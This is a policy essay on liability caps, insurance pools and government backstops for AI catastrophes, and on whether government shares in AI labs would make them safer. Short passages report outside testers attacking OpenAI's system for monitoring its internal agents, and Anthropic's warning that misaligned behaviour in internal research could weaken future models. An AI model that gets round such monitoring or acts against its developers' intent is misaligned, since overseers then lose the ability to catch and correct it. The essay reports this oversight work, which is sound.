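The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the usual model for proposals about AI. Private insurers wouldn't cover the whole risk of a reactor accident, and power companies wouldn't build reactors without a limit on what they might owe. At first, operators bought $60 million of private insurance and the government promised another $500 million. From 1975, Congress gradually replaced the government's share with money from the operators.

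The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives figures for the current arrangement, as of July 2025:

1. **Private insurance.** Every large plant must carry $500 million of cover for harm to the public. A group of insurers called American Nuclear Insurers sells it, at an average of about $1.5 million a year per site.
2. **The operators' pool.** If damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all 95 participating reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. That makes about $15 billion. The pool holds no money until an accident happens, and each operator pays its share in annual instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor.
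3. **A surcharge.** If claims exceed both layers, each operator can owe up to 5% more, or $7.9 million per reactor. This adds about $750 million.
4. **The cap.** Nobody in the industry owes the public anything beyond these amounts, which total a little over $16 billion.
5. **Congress.** Above the cap, Congress has committed itself to deciding whether victims need more help, but it hasn't promised a particular sum.

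An accident that did $10 billion of damage would therefore cost the insurers $500 million and the operators $100 million for each reactor they run, including reactors hundreds of miles from the accident. In return for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

The system's one large test was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. That was well within the $140 million of private cover then available, so the other operators paid nothing. A worse accident could far exceed the cap. Japan expects compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster to cost about 9 trillion yen, or roughly $60 billion.

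After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped offering the terrorism cover that builders and airlines needed. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer it and makes the government pay part of their largest losses. Under the rules in force since 2020, each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its relevant premiums from the year before, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $1.2 billion of losses would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million. The scheme covers up to $100 billion of insured losses a year.

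The government charges nothing upfront for this promise, though it can recover some of its costs later through a surcharge on policyholders. According to CSIS, a coalition of insurers and AI researchers led by AIUC described this in a 2026 report as a subsidy in practice. Under the nuclear scheme, the industry has to pay far more before taxpayers do.

### Insurers retreat from AI

Many companies' insurance policies cover AI accidents because nobody thought to exclude them. Insurers began to exclude them in 2025. The body that writes much of the industry's policy language produced exclusions for generative AI, which took effect in January 2026. CSIS reported that more than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions and that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April.

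The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover if an opponent's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint. AIG obtained the right to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to do so. In July 2026, the standard-setting body confirmed it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad AI exclusions in insurance policies could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some British insurers have instead begun to state explicitly that they cover AI (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*). A few specialist firms also sell AI cover, but usually for no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer.

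AI labs can't buy nearly enough insurance for the damage their AI might cause. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, to settle a copyright case, and used its own money.

Insurers mainly worry about many losses at once. They can cover house fires because few houses burn on the same day. But three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to the AIUC-led report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026). One faulty model could therefore hurt thousands of insured businesses at the same time.

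The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think these fears are exaggerated, and expect an insurance market to develop as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about everyday mistakes, since insurers already pay some AI claims under standard policies. Their argument is weaker for catastrophes. Standard policies have long excluded acts of war and failures of critical infrastructure, and some of the worst AI accidents might fall under those exclusions.

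### Proposals for AI

Sam Altman discussed the nuclear precedent with the economist Tyler Cowen in October 2025, three weeks before OpenAI's finance chief asked for a federal backstop. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman predicted that, given AI's likely economic impact, "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort" when something very large goes wrong. But he added, "I don't want them writing our insurance policies." Cowen had suggested that the government insures nuclear plants, but under Price-Anderson private insurers and the operators now provide all the money up to the liability cap.

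Trout has developed the idea furthest. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout draws on the nuclear precedent to argue that for a narrow set of catastrophes, the developer alone should be liable, whether or not it was at fault, but only up to a limit. A companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes making the government an explicit insurer of last resort for damage that private insurers can't cover. Labs would pay fees based on their risk, and the government could spend the money on safety research.

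Trout and colleagues now suggest layers of insurance like those for nuclear power. In their sketch, as CSIS describes it, each lab would have about $500 million of private cover, an industry pool would add cover in the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a backstop, but to wait for better data on AI incidents before setting its size. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private inspectors for AI, paid for the CSIS study, which also recommends inspectors.

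Weil would rely more on the courts. Suppose a lab causes a minor incident that does $50 million of damage but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a $500 billion catastrophe, which no company could pay for. The expected loss from that risk is $500 million. In Weil's scheme, a court could add $500 million in punitive damages to the ordinary $50 million, so that the lab paid for the risk while it still had the money. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* also recommends wider punitive damages, along with compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI.

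Weil concedes that labs might learn to prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore award these damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. Courts would have to estimate the odds of something that has never happened, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. And if no smaller incidents came before a catastrophe, there would be no earlier lawsuit in which to award the damages.

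### Who would pay for $100 billion of damage?

Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers then withdrew cover. Suppose an AI accident does $100 billion of damage, and the lab responsible has $2 billion of private insurance. Five labs, including that one, have each promised $4 billion to a $20 billion pool. The table shows who pays with and without a $22 billion legal cap on liability.

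| | Cap, no help from Congress | Cap, Congress pays the rest | No cap, lab has $30bn more | No cap, lab can pay in full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private insurers | $2bn | $2bn | $2bn | $2bn |
| Industry pool | $20bn | $20bn | $20bn | $20bn |
| Responsible lab, beyond its pool share | $0 | $0 | $30bn | $78bn |
| Taxpayers | $0 | $78bn | $0 | $0 |
| Victims, uncompensated | $78bn | $0 | $48bn | $0 |

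A cap makes no difference to victims if the lab has nothing left after paying its pool share. If the lab is rich, the cap moves up to $78 billion of the cost from its shareholders to victims or taxpayers. A cap is therefore harder to justify for Alphabet, or for Anthropic at its current value, than for a start-up. In exchange for the cap, victims would get some money without having to prove fault, and the other four labs would add $16 billion through the pool.

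That $16 billion is less certain to be paid than its nuclear equivalent. Power companies can sell electricity whether or not the public likes reactors, but an AI disaster could cut off funding for every lab at once. OpenAI, which depends on new investors to cover its losses, might then be unable to pay $4 billion. The pool would be dependable only if labs paid into it in advance or pledged collateral.

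### Safety inspection or subsidy?

Supporters argue that an insurer with its own money at risk will inspect labs and refuse to cover reckless ones. In 1894, American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body that still certifies products, because electrical fires were burning buildings down. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, partly because one company's accident could hurt them all.

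Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked little about customers' security, and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks. An insurer that demands expensive precautions can lose its customers to one that doesn't. Trout proposes a single mutual insurer, owned by the few large labs it covers, and a law requiring them to buy its catastrophe cover. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026), which Trout co-wrote, proposes that this insurer enforce standards and organise incident reviews. The labs would have good reason to watch each other, though they might also agree on standards that suited them all.

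How much insurers stand to lose limits the precautions they will demand. The safety measure described earlier costs $300 million a year and halves a 1% chance of the $100 billion accident. It would save a private insurer with $2 billion at risk only $10 million a year on average. A mutual that covered the whole $22 billion would save $110 million, so it would insist on cheaper precautions but probably not on this one.

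The responsible lab's incentive is just as weak under the cap. If its insurance premium fully reflected the lower risk, the measure would save it $10 million in premiums and $20 million in expected payments to the pool. Without the cap, a lab rich enough to pay for all the damage would save another $390 million, for a total of $420 million, and would buy the measure. The cap would thus remove the lab's financial reason to buy it, which is the effect of the subsidy that critics object to.

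A government that wanted to keep the cap could charge for it, as Trout proposes. The fair fee for covering the last $78 billion would be $780 million a year, or $390 million if the lab adopted the measure. The lab would again save $420 million by adopting it. But if officials estimated the chance of an accident at 0.1% when it was really 1%, they would charge only $78 million, and half that if the lab adopted the measure. Taxpayers would then be subsidizing the lab by about $700 million a year, and the discount would be far too small to cover the cost of the measure.

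For nuclear power, this subsidy seems modest. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the liability cap was worth less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor. But engineers had studied reactor accidents for decades by then, and government inspectors could shut down an unsafe plant whatever its insurers thought. Nobody has comparable data on AI. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests a cheap first step. The Treasury already makes insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and it could ask them to do the same for AI catastrophes.

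A backstop for AI would also need a much clearer trigger than one for nuclear reactors. Reactors are at known sites, and a radiation leak is easy to recognise. If a model's error spread through thousands of businesses, insurers could argue for years about whether it was one accident or thousands, and whether the model or its users caused it. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack because the insurers called it an act of war. Congress would have to define an AI catastrophe in advance and name the official who could declare one, or victims might also wait years for compensation.

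## Would a government stake make frontier AI safer?

Insurance pays for harm after it happens, but a government shareholder might help prevent harm if it could learn about dangers early, vote for caution, ease the pressure for profit or stop a dangerous project. The stakes labs have offered so far would do little to make this possible.

### Learning about dangers early

If the US government held 5% of Anthropic, it would mostly see what the company tells all its investors. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some company records, but these are mainly formal board papers, not test results for unreleased models. The government's Intel shares came with no special right to information.

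Outsiders who own no shares have learned much more. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has six employees working inside Anthropic with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen staff, and examined internal data on computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR. If such a researcher costs $500,000 a year, the study cost about $260,000 in staff time, while a 5% stake in Anthropic was worth $75 billion at the offer price.

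METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Faster progress leaves less time to find problems in one model before the next arrives. Investors who relied on Anthropic's public risk report in August would have read that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

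METR's access had limits too. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published findings, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removals, but readers can't check the evidence. The arrangement is also voluntary, so Anthropic could end it. A public inspector with a legal right of access wouldn't need the lab's permission and could act on secret evidence without publishing it.

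OpenAI has also let outside evaluators test the system it uses to monitor its internal AI agents. One employee of METR and one of the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses. When they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It now monitors all of these runs for its most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

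Owning shares in a lab could disqualify a government from evaluating it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need independence and specifies that they shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, so a government with even a 5% stake would not qualify.

### Votes, profit and the race between labs

A 5% stake would give the government few votes at Anthropic and no say over OpenAI's board. Even in a company with one vote per share, shareholders vote on directors and mergers, not on whether a model is ready for release. Among the current proposals, only Sanders's 50% tax would give the government enough votes to affect the outcome of shareholder votes.

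A government that doesn't need dividends might accept lower profits in return for more safety work, but the owners of the other 95% would still want their returns. But at Anthropic, those owners can't remove the founders, so much of the pressure on the company comes from competitors. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The company also expects to fall behind its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

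Suppose a lab would lose $10 billion in profit by testing a model for three more months, and $8 billion of that would go to its closest rival. A shareholder with 5% of the first lab would lose $500 million. A shareholder with 5% of both labs would lose only $100 million, because they would gain $400 million from their stake in the rival. A public fund that owned part of every lab would therefore have less reason to want them to race. But it would need influence over the labs to slow them down, and antitrust law exists partly to stop owners from weakening competition. If a rule made both labs run the same tests, neither would lose customers to the other by testing, regardless of who owned the shares.

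### Stopping a dangerous project

As an owner, a government could stop a project only if it had majority control or a golden share with a veto over such projects, and no lab has publicly offered either. Inspection rights alone wouldn't be enough. METR, which evaluates AI models, can warn the public about a lab but can't make it do anything. A binding government order can force a lab to act, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

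A controlling stake would let a government order a lab's managers to stop using an unreleased model for research, a power that most existing rules don't provide. The EU's AI Act, for example, mainly covers models that companies put on the market. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developers didn't intend) during internal research could introduce weaknesses into future models, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A licensing law could give a regulator the same power over every lab, but the United States doesn't have one.

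### What a delay would cost a public owner

One concern about OpenAI's reported offer of a 5% stake to the US government was that the stake would conflict with the government's role as regulator (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

Suppose officials could delay a new model from a lab worth $1.5 trillion. The delay would cut the lab's value by 1%, or $15 billion. It would also remove a 0.5% chance of an accident that would make the lab worthless and do $3 trillion of damage to everyone else. On average, avoiding the accident is worth $7.5 billion to shareholders and $15 billion to everyone else. The country as a whole would gain $7.5 billion from the delay, but the shareholders would lose $7.5 billion. A public fund with a 5% stake would lose $375 million of that.

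A government that cared equally about all its citizens would still order the delay. But the officials who run the fund would see the share price fall the next day, and nobody would ever know that the delay had prevented an accident.

The political pressure would grow with the size of the stake. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, a safety rule that cut the value of a 5% holding of Anthropic by 1% would cost each household about 28 cents a year. The same percentage fall in Sanders's $7 trillion fund would cost each household $26 a year, which voters might notice. A government with enough shares to control the labs would therefore also have the strongest financial reason not to slow them down.

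Governments already have a financial interest in the labs through tax. The US corporate tax takes 21% of a company's taxable profits, so a 5% stake would raise the public's share only to about 25%. The stake would still change officials' incentives, because tax revenue has no daily price and no official is responsible for the tax that one lab pays. The Treasury also collects tax from whichever lab succeeds, while a stake in OpenAI alone would give the government a reason to prefer OpenAI to its rivals.

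### Do regulators go easier on public facilities?

The best large-scale evidence comes from environmental law. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared publicly and privately owned facilities under the same US rules. Their data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. The comparison adjusted for earlier violations, local incomes and other differences such as the size of a utility or whether a plant was a major source of pollution.

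| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any Clean Air Act violation | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority Clean Air Act violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any penalty or warning for a clean-air violation | Almost no difference | No |
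| Fine for a clean-air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against a water utility | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke a clean-air rule in a typical year, so a 9% increase is only about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro added all other kinds of large polluters, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. In an earlier study of water utilities, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro read that study's detailed results as broadly consistent with their own.

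Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A private company can often raise prices to pay for cleaner equipment, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to fund it. When a regulator fines a public agency, the cost falls on the taxpayers it is supposed to protect. The regulator also can't credibly threaten to close the only water supplier in town. Public agencies have powerful allies, too. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court when it tried to build the Tellico Dam in breach of the Endangered Species Act, but Congress then gave it an exemption.

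This warning applies more to state-owned labs than to labs in which the state owns a few shares. Governments owned the public facilities in the study outright, and most of the utilities were local agencies with limited budgets. A lab with a 5% public shareholder could still raise money from investors, and the public would bear only $100 million of a $2 billion fine. If the government owned half the lab, the public would bear $1 billion, and officials would have more reason to object. Political influence could matter even with a small stake if the lab's managers could ask the White House to overrule a regulator, though a well-connected private company can try that too.

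The study also doesn't prove that private ownership is safer overall. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky cautioned that privatisation can cause problems such as a loss of accountability, and suggested giving public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

### Would a public owner loosen limits on military use?

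The case for a public stake assumes that the government would be more cautious than the lab. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits on its models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

Anthropic had let the department use Claude for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other limits but kept these two. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't address the kinds of surveillance AI had made possible.

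On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The company replied that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products on 27 February, and Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk the following week.

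The courts have disagreed about this. In August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a broader 2018 law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The two judges in the majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The third, Karen Henderson, warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

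There is a serious argument for the Pentagon's position. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that a supplier that controls how the armed forces may use a vital system creates uncertainty in an operation. Voters can remove a president but not a lab's chief executive. However, this argument is about who should set the limits, and it doesn't make autonomous weapons or mass surveillance any safer.

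A government that controlled Anthropic's board could have removed both limits at one meeting, without an ultimatum or a court case. A non-voting 5% stake wouldn't have given it that power. A golden share wouldn't let officials remove a limit directly either, but they could use a veto meant for safety to loosen military limits, by refusing to approve a new model until the lab accepted "all lawful uses".

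The government can also put pressure on a lab through its other powers. *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. At the third quarter's pace, that is under $680 million a year. Yet Anthropic warned in its prospectus that bad relations with governments could drive away commercial customers, partners and staff. It also warned that its views on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. A lab that gave the government shares to improve relations might also give way on the permitted uses of its models.

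If one lab refuses, the government can find another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that many others had never raised the concerns it had, and by June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune. If the government controlled every leading lab, none of them could refuse.

### Concentrated power, public and private

Governments need many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse illegal or cruel ones. If AI systems did more of the work of soldiers, police and analysts, a leader would need fewer people's cooperation. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI could concentrate power within countries and help authoritarian governments build surveillance states, according to Nolan. A state that owned the leading labs would have this technology as well as an army, a police force and the power to tax.

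Control of the private labs is already concentrated, however, and not only among Anthropic's founders. Porcaro points out that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but controls 61% of the votes. Citizens can't vote out the people who control these labs, and those people could judge a dangerous model as poorly as any politician. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to check its founders, but Mowshowitz sees it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

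Public ownership would replace some private power with public power, but it wouldn't necessarily create a new check on either. The Pentagon dispute reached two courts because the company was separate from the government and could sue it. The managers of a state-owned lab would have had little reason to sue their owner, and the public might never have heard of the disagreement. A small non-voting stake would preserve most of this separation.

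### Making a public shareholder less conflicted

Some designs could reduce these problems, though each leaves something unsolved.

Congress could put the shares in a passive fund whose managers have no contact with regulators. Norway's oil fund, for example, may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any company. A fund with small holdings across the whole market would have little reason to protect one lab from a delay, especially if another lab in the fund gained that lab's customers. But a strict safety rule for all labs would lower the value of many of its holdings at once, and politicians who had promised dividends would still care about that. The fund would also do nothing to make the labs safer, since it would gain no information and cast few votes.

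A second option is to separate the agency that owns the shares from the one that regulates the labs. Until 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it up after critics argued that the two tasks conflicted. The Commerce Department now has a similar mix of roles. It negotiated the Intel stake, restricts exports of AI models and tests them through its AI standards centre, so it would be a poor choice to hold shares in a lab. But two agencies could still answer to the same president, who could tell the regulator to be lenient with a company whose rising share price was good publicity.

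A golden share with no economic value avoids the profit motive, because the government gains nothing when the lab's value rises. Officials could still use it for purposes other than safety, as they used the U.S. Steel share to protect jobs. To prevent this, the contract could limit the veto to models that fail a published test conducted by independent evaluators, and require officials to explain publicly if they let such a model through. Even then, the government might waive the veto for a model that the armed forces wanted. The golden share also would not cover rival labs or pay for safety research, and the test could miss dangers that emerge after it is written.

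Publishing the terms of a government stake would let competitors and journalists check whether a lab was getting favours, which is hard to do with the government's current holdings. But it wouldn't reveal a phone call in which an official hinted that the lab should drop a limit.

An end date would stop a temporary stake from becoming permanent, but it would also give the government a reason to want a high share price just before it sold. If a fund sold $15 billion of Anthropic shares once a year, a safety order that cut the price by 10% just before a sale would cost it $1.5 billion. Selling a little every week on a schedule fixed in advance would make the timing of any single order matter less. But in a five-year sale, the government would still hold more than half of its stake for the first two and a half years, and the models released in that time might be the ones that most needed strict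 regulation.
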